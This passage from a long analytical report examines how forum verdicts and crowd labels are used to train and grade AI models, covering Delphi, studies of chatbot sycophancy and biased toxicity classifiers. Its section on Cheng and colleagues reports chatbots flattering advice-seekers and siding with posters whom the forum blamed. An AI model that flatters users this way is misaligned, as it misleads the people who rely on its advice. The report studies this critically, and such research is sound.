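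Chen and colleagues asked the same people twice, whereas Goglia and colleagues mostly compared people who commented before the reveal with those who commented after it. Only about 1% of the forum's users came back to give a new verdict, and the two groups may have been different kinds of people. People who become less confident when they learn that they are in the minority may also leave the verdict out of their comment, or not comment at all. Leaving it out would be consistent with the rise in comments without verdicts, though the forum study could not establish why they rose.

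The timing also limits what the forum study can reveal about the labels, because comments written after 18 hours cannot change the bot's verdict. Any conformity in those comments would affect only researchers who count every comment. Influence on the label has to happen earlier, while people are still voting and can already read others' comments. An early lead may then attract more votes, as planted upvotes did in Muchnik et al.'s experiment, and a difference of 1 or 2 points between the genders could grow into a clear win for one side.

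A developer who wants independent judgments could use only the verdicts posted in the first few minutes, when there are few other comments to read. That would leave fewer verdicts on each post, all from people who happened to be online when it appeared.

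## Models trained and graded on r/AmItheAsshole verdicts

Researchers have trained models on the conflicts people describe on r/AmItheAsshole and have used the forum's verdicts to grade models trained on other data. Training can pass on the biases of the users who judge those conflicts. Grading carries a different risk, because it counts every disagreement with the forum's verdicts as an error.

### Scruples and Social Chemistry 101

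*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collected 32,766 posts from late 2018 and early 2019, along with 626,714 judgments. It counted the verdicts in direct replies to each post instead of using the bot's label. It left out replies to other comments, partly to make the judgments more independent.

Lourie and colleagues wanted models to predict how the community would split, not only which side would win. A single probability is ambiguous. If a model gives a 50% chance that a commenter will blame the poster, the community may be evenly divided, or it may be unanimous in a direction the model can't predict. They therefore changed the model's last step so that it outputs a range of possible splits, each with its own probability. The probability is concentrated near 50% when the model confidently predicts an even split, and spread more widely when its prediction is uncertain.

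Half of the posts had eight judgments or fewer, which limits how well a model can learn how divided the community is over a post. Even when the community is evenly divided, eight independent commenters will split 6 to 2, or more lopsidedly, about 29% of the time. Some posts that look clear-cut are therefore probably contested.

Scruples also contains 10,000 pairs of actions taken from post titles. Paid crowd workers, rather than forum members, chose the less ethical action in each pair. In one pair, all five workers thought it was worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

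*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) used r/AmItheAsshole only as a source of situations. Forbes and colleagues gave crowd workers 104,000 one-sentence prompts and asked for one to five rules of thumb for each, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". About 30,000 prompts were titles of posts on the forum. The others came from r/confessions, the advice column Dear Abby and a collection of short stories. The workers wrote 292,000 rules without seeing the forum's verdicts, so the rules express the workers' own norms about the kinds of conflict Reddit users bring up. The project was limited to English-speaking cultures in North America.

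### What Delphi learned from

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI launched Delphi, an online system that answered moral questions from the public. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes the Commonsense Norm Bank, the 1.7 million examples used to train and test Delphi.

| Source | Examples | Where the situations came from |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | 1,449,134 | Reddit titles, an advice column and short stories |
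| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Stories that crowd workers wrote around Social Chemistry rules |
| Scruples, pairs of actions only | 28,296 | Titles of r/AmItheAsshole posts |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 28,242 | Social media posts, some of them offensive |
| ETHICS, short scenarios only | 20,948 | Scenarios that crowd workers wrote |

Social Chemistry supplied 1.4 million of the examples, or 87%. Delphi's developers made about five examples from each rule by rewording actions as questions, adding context, and generating contrary versions of the rules for the model to reject, so the number of separate judgments is much smaller.

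Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that r/AmItheAsshole supplied all or much of the material in three of Delphi's five sources. The judgments, however, came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The forum therefore influenced which situations Delphi learned about, while the workers decided what was acceptable in them. In an updated account in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe the workers as primarily educated, white and American. Using paid workers instead of the forum's members therefore did little to widen the range of countries represented.

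### How Delphi answered

Delphi replied to a typed situation with a short judgment such as "it's rude". Its judgments could change with context, so it rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. On examples held back from training, it matched the workers' labels 92.8% of the time. Without being shown examples, OpenAI's GPT-3 matched 60.2% and GPT-4 79.5%. This comparison favours Delphi, because the same kind of workers had labelled its training data.

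Small changes of wording could reverse Delphi's answers. Jiang and colleagues report that it labelled practising drums okay at 12:15pm but rude at 12:30pm, and genocide okay "if it creates jobs". According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi labelled spending $15 billion on Christmas presents for one's children wasteful but spending $15 million acceptable. The developers added a disclaimer within days and soon afterwards required visitors to accept a set of terms.

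Delphi's developers measured its social bias by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities to produce statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall and with 6.1% of those about socioeconomic groups. Some of these errors may come from Delphi treating the statements as descriptions of the world, where poor people often lack such rights in practice. When the developers changed "have" to "should have", the overall rate of disagreement fell to 0.2%.

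Delphi's developers conceded that it mostly reflected American expectations. For example, it called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there consider it unclean. The 2025 account makes more modest claims than the original, which described teaching machines "moral sense". It presents Delphi as a predictor of American participants' judgments and says it is not ready to be an authoritative guide to everyday ethical decisions.

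A hybrid version of Delphi checks its answers against general principles such as "do not kill". It did 3.7% better than the original on morally charged questions designed to make Delphi fail, but 2.0% worse on the Norm Bank. Badly applied rules may explain some of that loss, but correcting a crowd's prejudices is also likely to reduce accuracy somewhat on a test that the crowd labelled.

### Description or moral advice?

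Talat and colleagues object that Delphi turns a description of opinion into a moral instruction. A survey might show that most workers disapprove of an action, whereas Delphi outputs the judgment that the action is wrong. They argue that giving a moral judgment is a normative act whatever the developer intended, and that training on pooled judgments treats the average view as correct. Users also can't argue with Delphi or hold it responsible, and the workers whose judgments it recombines don't know what it outputs. Talat and colleagues therefore regard such systems as "unsafe at any accuracy".

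Delphi's developers replied to critics in a revised version of their paper. They say they built Delphi from descriptive claims about what people believe, without imposing principles of correct behaviour. They add that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, so leaving people's norms out of models is not neutral. In the 2025 account, they also argue that learning from many people's judgments leaves researchers less room to impose their own.

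The reply describes the training data correctly, but it doesn't justify the form of the answers. Delphi's answer was "it's rude" when it could have been that most American crowd workers would call the act rude. Predicting how verdicts will split, as Lourie and colleagues tried to do, avoids this problem, but readers may still treat the split as more than a description. Chen and colleagues found that a percentage from r/AmItheAsshole, shown by itself, made some people doubt their own verdict.

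The human rights test is also hard to reconcile with a purely descriptive project. If the aim were only to predict what workers think, Delphi's denial of a right to homeless people would be an error only if the workers would have affirmed that right. The developers counted every denial as bias. They acknowledge using normative standards for evaluation, and they cite the philosopher John Rawls, who held that moral theory has to work "from both ends", using principles and common judgments to revise each other. This is a reasonable defence of Delphi as one component of a larger system, but it doesn't support presenting Delphi's output to the public as an answer.

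Rawls's work also supports the developers' method less than they suggest. They trace the method to a procedure he proposed in 1951 for finding patterns in people's moral judgments, but that procedure used only the considered judgments of competent judges, people who were informed, reasonable and had nothing to gain from the verdict. Mechanical Turk workers may meet this standard, but nobody selected them for it.

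### When agreement is evidence of what is right

Talat and colleagues compare pooled moral judgments to a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close to the true weight, but the researchers argue that morality has no single, empirically verifiable answer for an average to approach. They also give examples of majorities that were wrong, including past defenders of slavery and present-day Europeans hostile to the Roma.

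These points are in tension. If a majority can be wrong about the Roma, then there is something for it to be wrong about, even if nobody can measure it. The more important difference is that someone can weigh the ox to check whether the crowd guesses well, while no equivalent test exists for a crowd's moral judgment.

The Condorcet jury theorem, the classic argument for trusting majorities, depends on each voter being more likely to be right than wrong, which isn't known for r/AmItheAsshole voters. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Adding people makes the majority more accurate in the first case and less accurate in the second, and the size of the majority doesn't show which case applies.

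Agreement can still be evidence for a claim if people are more likely to agree on it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose they would agree 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. Someone who was 50% confident in the claim should then become 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75% confident after learning that people agree. But if the majority benefits from the belief, as slaveholders did, it might agree 90% of the time in either case, and its agreement would not be evidence.

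Etiquette is different because agreement helps make the rule. Running a blender at 5am is rude largely because the neighbours think it is. A survey of people who live under a custom is therefore excellent evidence about it, but a survey of outsiders may be nearly worthless, as with customs about using the left hand in India. The Norm Bank mixes customs with moral claims, and its developers defend this by citing psychologists who doubt that the two can be separated. Even if the boundary is blurred, an unrepresentative sample is most harmful where local custom determines what is appropriate.

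A crowd judging moral claims doesn't have to mirror the population, but its members shouldn't all have the same reason to be mistaken. Slavery seemed to have consensus support only to people who didn't ask the enslaved. Where the enslaved were a minority, including them in a vote might not have changed the result, but it would have shown that the people slavery harmed disagreed. Averaging the votes hides that disagreement. On r/AmItheAsshole, commenters tend to side with their own gender in disputes between men and women, so a verdict that both male and female commenters support is better evidence than one with the same number of supporters who are all women.

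Verdicts provide less evidence when people influence each other. If the correlation between any two people's verdicts is ρ, then n verdicts give about as precise an estimate of the average as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand verdicts are about as informative as ten independent ones. If each person has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of this thousand would be right only about three times in four, while the majority of a thousand independent verdicts would almost always be right.

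Commenters' verdicts would not be fully independent even if they never read one another's replies, because they all read the same account from one party to the dispute. If the poster left out something important, the omission misleads all of them. Since people usually tell a story in their own favour, a verdict against the poster is better evidence than a verdict for the poster.

Delphi's developers have a stronger argument when they cite research in law, anthropology and psychology that finds important similarities between different societies' moral systems, since people in distant societies have fewer reasons to make the same mistake. But this agreement supports general principles, such as not harming others without cause, and rarely settles who was at fault in a quarrel at a wedding. The forum's verdict on most individual posts is worth taking seriously, but it is weaker evidence than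 the number of votes suggests.

### Verdicts as an answer key

Cheng, Lee and colleagues used the forum to test whether chatbots flatter people who ask for advice (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, March 2026). They gave 11 models 2,000 posts whose official verdict, taken from the top comment, was "you're the asshole". According to the paper's 2025 preprint, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases, compared with 0% for humans.

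The human figure is necessarily 0% because the researchers included only posts where the forum had blamed the poster. Individual people would sometimes side with the poster. If 25% of the commenters on each post defended the poster, a randomly chosen commenter would do so 25% of the time, but the human figure would still be 0%. The fair comparison is with individual commenters, or with a new group of people who judge the same posts.

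Selecting only these posts also makes it hard to distinguish flattery from random error. A model that chose between the two verdicts at random would side with the poster 50% of the time, almost exactly the reported rate. Separating the two would also require posts that the forum decided in the poster's favour. A flattering model would side with nearly all of those posters, while a random one would side with about half.

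The verdicts on these posts are probably more trustworthy than average, because the forum blamed the poster after hearing only the poster's side. The Decoder describes a poster who hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply explained that visitors are meant to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up. Few people would call the forum's verdict arbitrary, though the preprint notes that its human answers probably reflect American norms.

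The paper's other results depend much less on the forum.

| Test | Result | Role of r/AmItheAsshole |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for general advice | Models endorsed the user's actions 47 points more often than humans, who did so 39% of the time | Its verdicts did not select the requests, but some of the human answers were top-voted Reddit replies |
| 6,560 statements about harmful or irresponsible actions | Models endorsed 47% | Its verdicts were not the standard |
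| Experiments with written scenarios | People who read flattering replies felt more in the right and less willing to make amends | Supplied the scenarios and the judgment that the user was wrong |
| Live chats about participants' own conflicts | Same direction, smaller effects | None in the conflicts discussed |

The headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do, seems to combine the general advice with the forum posts. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* attributes it to both sets, and 49 is the average of their separate gaps, 47 and 51. If so, half of the figure comes from the forum posts, where the human rate was fixed at 0%. Excluding those posts would barely change the figure, because the gap is about the same size for general advice, where the human rate could vary.

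The 47% endorsement rate for harmful actions excludes replies that neither explicitly endorsed nor rejected the action. The typical model took an explicit position on only about 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly 10% of the full set. Cheng and colleagues report that their findings hold under broader definitions that include implicit endorsement.

The experiments are the strongest part of the paper. The published version has three, with 2,405 participants in total. In the live-chat experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Because the assignment was random, the flattery probably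 caused the difference, regardless of who was at fault. But whether the change was harmful depends on who was at fault, and nobody had independently judged that.

### Matching the spread of verdicts

A model that always picked the forum's winning verdict would still misrepresent a divided community. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) therefore compared the share of commenters who found the poster's behaviour acceptable with how often a model did when asked repeatedly. They used 1,618 dilemmas from the second half of 2024 and 51,776 judgments. Because models may have memorised forum posts, they had a model reword each dilemma and kept only the 7.2% it no longer recognised as coming from r/AmItheAsshole.

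The best single models, from OpenAI, missed the human share by 25 percentage points on average. They did well when commenters agreed, but on the most divided dilemmas the gap grew to about 34 points. Chance explains only part of that gap, since with 32 judgments per dilemma, the average in this dataset, a perfect model would still miss by about 10 points on an evenly split case. The models often gave the same answer nearly every time, usually "acceptable". This supports Cheng and colleagues' claim that models are lenient, with evidence that doesn't rely on posts selected for blame.

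The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 82% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35% for the commenters' top ten. Russo and colleagues then prompted models with sets of values sampled from what commenters had cited on similar topics, which improved the match with human judgments by 64%. Telling models to answer as commenters of a particular age and gender had not helped. The sampled values better represent disagreement on the forum, but they still leave out people who never comment there.

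Another option is to predict each commenter's verdict separately. In *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022) did this for 210,000 verdicts from 13,000 commenters, using each person's other comments. Their best model was right 86% of the time when it had seen other people's verdicts on the same post during training. On new posts, accuracy fell to between 67% and 70%. Always guessing "not the asshole" would have done about as well, since about 71% of the verdicts favoured the poster. The models had apparently learned how the community judged particular posts, and much less about how individuals would judge a new one.

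### Whose ratings models match, and how stable they are

*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested whose views language models match most closely. The study took 400 rules from Social Chemistry, a quarter of them based on r/AmItheAsshole titles, and asked 11 models what share of people would agree with each. It then compared the models' answers with those of 100 American crowd workers, grouped by characteristics such as gender, age and income.

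All 11 models came closest to workers under 40, nine of them to those aged 18 to 29. Eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, but the other three were closest to those earning under $30,000. There was no clear pattern by gender, with six models closer to women and five to men. Galarnyk and colleagues conclude that models align with younger and wealthier adults.

The age result is more consistent than the income result, but neither is strong evidence. Dividing 100 people by age or income leaves small groups, and the workers agreed with one another no more than chance would predict. The closest group also may not be much closer than the next. Finally, the workers were predicting other people's agreement, so their answers may reflect their picture of society more than their own norms.

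All these comparisons assume that a model's verdicts are stable. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this with 2,939 forum posts from early 2025 and four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Changing a trivial detail or removing a sentence altered 7.5% of verdicts, about the same rate as when a model judged an unchanged post again. Retelling the same conflict from a different point of view, without the forum's usual language, altered 24.3%. Models were more likely to blame the narrator when the post added that most people the narrator had talked to thought the narrator had overreacted, and often also when it added that the narrator had done nothing wrong.

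Changing the instructions affected the verdicts even more. When the researchers asked for the explanation before the verdict, or moved the instructions to a different part of the prompt, the verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time. Verdicts on ordinary posts are probably more stable than this, because the sample contained equal numbers of each type of verdict, including the rare "no one at fault" cases, where the models were least consistent. Newer models may also be more consistent.

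This instability makes a figure such as Cheng and colleagues' 51% less precise than it looks. With 2,000 posts, the sampling error for one model is only about 2 percentage points either way. Changing the instructions could alter a much larger share of the individual verdicts, although changes in opposite directions would partly cancel out. A developer who grades a model against the forum should therefore repeat the test with several sets of instructions and report the range.

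## Offence classifiers trained on crowd labels

Developers of programs that detect offensive comments have often paid people to label the training data instead of collecting judgments from a community. Bias is easier to study in paid labels, because researchers can ask raters about themselves and have several people judge the same comment, neither of which is usually possible with moderation logs or vote totals.

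### Training on one group, testing on another

In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) tested whether a classifier's errors depend on the gender of the people who labelled its training data. They used 100,000 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Ten workers from CrowdFlower, a marketplace for small paid tasks, had rated each comment on a five-point scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". The instructions described a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and somewhat likely to make the reader leave the discussion. About 56% of the workers were men and 29% were women; the rest gave another answer or none.

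Anyone with a record of who gave each label can repeat the method:

1. Keep only comments that both men and women rated.
2. For each comment, draw ten of the men's ratings at random, allowing repeats, and average them. Do the same for women and for a balanced mix.
3. Repeat the draw to produce ten training sets of each kind, and train a classifier on each set.
4. Test every classifier on new comments, using men's, women's and mixed labels in turn as the correct answers.

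The table gives the share of toxic comments that the classifiers caught.

| Classifier trained on | Tested on men's labels | Tested on women's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Men's labels | 46% | 42% |
| Women's labels | 47% | 43% |

Classifiers trained on men's labels and those trained on women's labels were both 4 points worse at predicting women's judgments than men's. If they had learned a specifically male or female standard, each kind would have done relatively better on its own group's labels. Replacing the male raters with women would therefore not have closed the gap.

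The gap may come from noise in the women's labels. Women agreed with one another slightly less than men did (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.468 for women and 0.494 for men, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Each comment also had fewer female raters than male ones, and drawing ten ratings from three women only repeats the same three opinions. If a comment had six male raters and three female ones with equally varied opinions, the random error in the women's average would be about 1.4 times as large as in the men's. The mixed classifiers, which could draw on more people, caught more toxic comments in all three tests.

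In Binns and colleagues' study, the classifiers missed more of the comments that women found toxic than of those that men found toxic, while the share of acceptable comments they correctly left alone was similar for both groups. Binns and colleagues describe this as more false positives when predicting women's judgments, but the rates they report point to more false negatives. The type of error matters because a developer should reduce false positives if a group is leaving a forum because moderators delete its comments, but false negatives if the group is leaving because of abuse.

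The lack of a difference between the two kinds of classifier is weak evidence that men and women have the same norms. The classifiers used only words and two-word phrases, and missed more than half of the toxic comments. Binns and colleagues chose gender mainly because it gave them large, equal groups, and they did not aim to generalise about men and women. They expect other divisions, such as political ones, to matter more on many sites.

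A developer could adapt the method to subreddit removals by grouping moderators by username or length of service. The groups would need to have judged the same or similar comments. Otherwise, a difference in removals could reflect what each group saw. A developer cannot group anonymous votes this way.

### African American English

Two papers from 2019 compared writers instead of raters and found a much larger bias. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets labelled by paid crowd workers. They used each tweet's wording to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English, which many web-text filters also disfavour. The more likely a tweet was to be in this variety, the more likely workers were to have labelled it "offensive" in one collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the other (0.35).

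Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. The table shows how often they gave tweets a label that the workers had not.

| Label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive (first collection) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Abusive (second collection) | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem. In the first collection, the classifier was more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). Workers had labelled 77% of all tweets in this collection offensive, and the correlation implies a higher share for those in African American English. A classifier could therefore match most of the labels by calling nearly everything in that variety offensive. The false positive rates are also measured against the workers' labels, so they exclude any harmless tweet that the workers mislabelled as offensive.

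The bias persisted on other tweets. The first classifier rated tweets in African American English 39% likely to be offensive on average, against 19% for those in white-aligned English. The gap was smaller (20% against 14%) between tweets by self-reported African American and white users, probably because many African Americans also tweet in mainstream English.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found that the problem extended beyond crowd workers. They trained a classifier on each of five collections of labelled tweets and ran it on tweets by people who mostly used one of the two varieties of English. The table shows how often each classifier applied a negative label.

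| Who labelled the training tweets | Label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Feminist and anti-racist activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Paid crowd workers in the United States | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Another group of researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Paid crowd workers, 48% of them in Venezuela | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

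The activists' labels produced about as large a ratio as the crowd workers' did. Part of that ratio may come from how researchers chose the tweets, so the similarity does not show that activists are equally biased. The activists labelled tweets from the same keyword search that the first group of researchers used. Searches for abusive terms can over-represent African American English, because some of the terms are common in it. If most examples of a dialect in the training data contain a supposed slur, a classifier may learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of abuse.

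The figures in the table are raw rates, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in how often people use words that raters find offensive. To check, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same word. One such word was a form of the n-word that African Americans often use innocuously. It appeared 15 times as often in the African American English tweets. Among tweets containing it, the classifier trained on American crowd workers' labels called 42% of those in African American English offensive, against 35% of the others. The gap reversed for the more serious label of hate speech, which the classifier gave to 58% of the African American English tweets and 65% of the others.

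Differences in vocabulary therefore explain part of the disparity, but not all of it. Among tweets containing a common sexist insult, the classifier trained on the last collection was 2.7 times as likely to label those in African American English as hateful. Davidson and colleagues had no independent judgment of which tweets were abusive, and their method of identifying the dialect may have relied on some of the same words as the classifiers.

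### Giving raters the missing context

Sap and colleagues also tested whether knowing more about a tweet's writer changed how raters judged it. They asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw no extra information, another saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third saw the writer's likely race. The table shows how often the workers answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

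| Information given to workers | Offensive to me | Could offend someone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Writer's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced workers' ratings of whether a tweet could offend someone, but only the writer's likely race significantly reduced their ratings of whether it offended them personally.

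The experiment did not isolate the effect of knowing the dialect, because the instructions also told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have followed that advice or tried not to seem prejudiced. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and the study did not test whether the new labels were closer to the judgments of people who speak the dialect. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, adds that priming raters can sometimes encourage their biases.

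Other researchers have tried to correct the bias without asking raters to relabel the data. The survey describes a method that uses GPT-3 to reword a tweet from African American English into white-aligned English. If the reworded tweet has a non-toxic label, the original gets one too. This would help when an innocent greeting has been labelled toxic, but it could label an insulting tweet non-toxic if the rewording removes the insult.

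*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) used adversarial training to discourage a classifier from relying on signs of African American English. This substantially reduced false positives for text in that dialect, with little effect on overall performance. A larger drop in measured performance would not necessarily have meant the method failed, since the test labels may share the raters' bias, as with the hybrid version of Delphi.

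### Raters who share the identity under discussion

A more direct approach is to hire raters from the groups that comments are about. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), a Google study, compared three groups of paid American raters aged 18 to 35. One group identified as African American, one as LGBTQ and a control group as neither. Five people from each group rated each of 25,500 news comments. The researchers had selected a third of the comments for mentioning African Americans and another third for mentioning LGBTQ people.

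The average differences were small. The odds that a control rater would call a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of an LGBTQ rater. If LGBTQ raters called 20% of comments toxic, control raters would call about 19.3% toxic. African American and control raters did not differ significantly on toxicity, but African American raters were more likely to report threats and identity attacks, and less likely to report insults.

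These averages hide disagreements in opposite directions. One sarcastic comment predicted that people would describe a white man who had shot two police officers as mentally ill rather than as a terrorist. All five control raters called it toxic, but no African American raters did. The ratings were reversed for a comment that pointedly noted that a killer was black and the victims were white. A classifier trained on the control group's labels could therefore remove a complaint about racism and leave up a remark that African American readers find toxic.

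Goyal and colleagues chose these examples from the 100 comments with the largest disagreements. Overall, the average ratings of the African American and control groups differed by at least 1 point on a four-point scale for 12.4% of comments. Some of these differences must be due to chance. If people are evenly divided between "toxic" and "not toxic", two random groups of five from the same population will differ by that much about 11% of the time. For a comment that only a fifth of people find toxic, the figure is about 4%.

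Of the comments with large disagreements, 71% mentioned African American or LGBTQ people, compared with about half of those with no disagreement. This fits the idea that raters' identities affect their labels, although it could also happen if such comments divide people within every group.

Recruitment may have made the groups more alike. Applicants had to answer at least 75% of the screening questions correctly, and the contractor chose those who scored highest. The questions avoided ambiguous examples about the two identities, but anyone with a very different idea of toxicity would still have struggled to qualify.

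The researchers then trained a model on each group's labels. Each score below is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen toxic or hateful text above a randomly chosen acceptable one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Test | Control raters' model | LGBTQ raters' model | African American raters' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck, a set of written test cases | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
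| Civil Comments, a set of news comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

The LGBTQ raters' model did best on HateCheck and worst on the news comments. Its lower score on the news comments may partly reflect a difference in standards, because general crowd workers had supplied the labels it was scored against. The model was better than the control model at separating harmless comments that contained "queer" from toxic ones without the word. The African American raters' model was worse than the control model at this, so hiring raters from one minority may not help another.

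Identity is also an imperfect guide to what people believe. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, October 2026) cites later work by Sap and others, which found that raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. A pool with the right mix of races could still contain many people who hold racist beliefs.

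### When users report accounts of racism

Ordinary users can make the same mistake as paid raters. One study examined posts on a social network for neighbours in which people described their own experiences of racism. Five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent language models, disproportionately flagged these posts as toxic, and human users disproportionately flagged them for removal.

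A classifier that judges words alone is likely to struggle with posts describing racist abuse, because they often repeat the abusive words. People who report these posts can read the whole story, but some may regard any discussion of racism as divisive or out of place on a neighbourhood site. If moderators act on those reports, a classifier trained on the removals will learn to treat descriptions of racism as breaking the community's norms.

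In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who merely saw this kind of suppression came to view the community, and their own place in it, more negatively. The experiment did not measure whether people left, but if they did, the labels could become more biased because fewer of the people most likely to object would be contributing judgments.

Rewording the site's guidelines reduced the flagging across the political spectrum. This remedy resembles Sap and colleagues' instructions to raters, but it changes what users report. Reports from before and after a change in guidelines may therefore reflect different standards, even if they come from the same people. A developer who combines several years of reports should track which guidelines applied to each one.

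### Recent filters and guard models

Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, found that AutoMod, a filter that the streaming site Twitch offers to people who run live chats, both missed hateful comments and blocked harmless ones. They sent more than 107,000 comments to private test channels, mostly with the filter at its strictest setting. AutoMod flagged only 22% of the hateful comments, and 6.8% of those from two datasets of implied hate. When the researchers added slurs to hateful messages, it removed every message. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless examples that used sensitive words to educate or empower people.

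The comments behind the 22% figure came from research datasets, including one designed to fool classifiers, and were counted as hateful based on those datasets' labels. The figure therefore does not estimate how much hate AutoMod catches in ordinary chats. Little is publicly known about how AutoMod works, so raters' bias may not be the cause of its errors. But the results show that a filter in current use can be both too strict and too lenient towards speech about the same groups.

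Sabadin and colleagues argue that both errors occur because systems judge the words in a message instead of what the message does. All three have ties to a company that develops tools for detecting harmful behaviour, so they have an interest in this explanation. They declare the conflict and did not test the company's products.

The test of existing systems used public cases in 11 languages. Some were harmless statements that resemble hate, such as a post quoting an insult to condemn it. Others were hateful statements without slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The systems included three guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a text is safe. The ranking score is again the probability that a system ranks a hateful case above a harmless one. For the word list and the human annotators, it is the average of their accuracy on the two kinds of case.

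| System | Harmless cases flagged, English | Implicit hate missed, English | Ranking score, English | Ranking score, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 | 0.59 |
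| Native-speaking annotators | | | 0.99 | 0.86 |

Newer and larger models are clearly better at telling hateful text from harmless text in English, but they still make many mistakes. PolyGuard missed almost no implicit hate but flagged most of the harmless cases. The smaller Qwen3Guard model flagged 52% of harmless cases with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves. The larger models barely improved on the smaller one in Arabic, or in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between languages grew.

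These results may understate what current AI can do. The guard models are much smaller than the leading chatbots, and their developers built them to screen requests to chatbots under a broad safety policy, not to moderate hate speech. The test gives good evidence that these models still misread slurs in context, but it compared languages rather than dialects of English, so it does not establish how they treat African American English.

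In French, all three guard models matched or outperformed the native-speaking annotators, who scored only 0.70. The annotators called 55% of the cases labelled harmless by the test hateful. Native-speaking experts had written or checked those cases, so both sides of the disagreement knew French. The models' apparent success in French depends on treating one group's answers as correct.

### From paid raters to community members

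Classifiers can learn a bias against a dialect from moderators' removals as well as from paid workers' labels, and the tests that Sap, Davidson and their colleagues used would work on either kind of data.

The size of the bias is much less likely to carry over. Paid raters usually saw an isolated tweet by a stranger, while a volunteer moderator can read the surrounding conversation and may know the writer. On a forum where many members use African American English, moderators probably understand it better than most crowd workers do. On other forums, moderators may be just as unfamiliar with it as crowd workers, and may have personal grudges that a paid rater would not.

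The correct answers also come from different sources. In Goyal and colleagues' data, five people from each group judged every comment, so a low toxicity score reflects their judgment. On Reddit, a comment may stay up because moderators approved of it or because none saw it. A false positive rate based on comments that stayed up therefore includes both the classifier's mistakes and violations that moderators missed.

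A developer can choose paid raters and rewrite their instructions, but can only check past removals, for example with a small paid study. The developer could take a few hundred removed and kept comments in African American English, match them with comments in mainstream English on similar topics, and hire speakers of both varieties to judge them under the subreddit's own rules. If moderators had removed far more of the acceptable comments in African American English than in mainstream English, counting only comments that both groups of raters accepted, the developer would have good reason not to train on those removals as they stand.

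## Simulated moderator teams and who is protected

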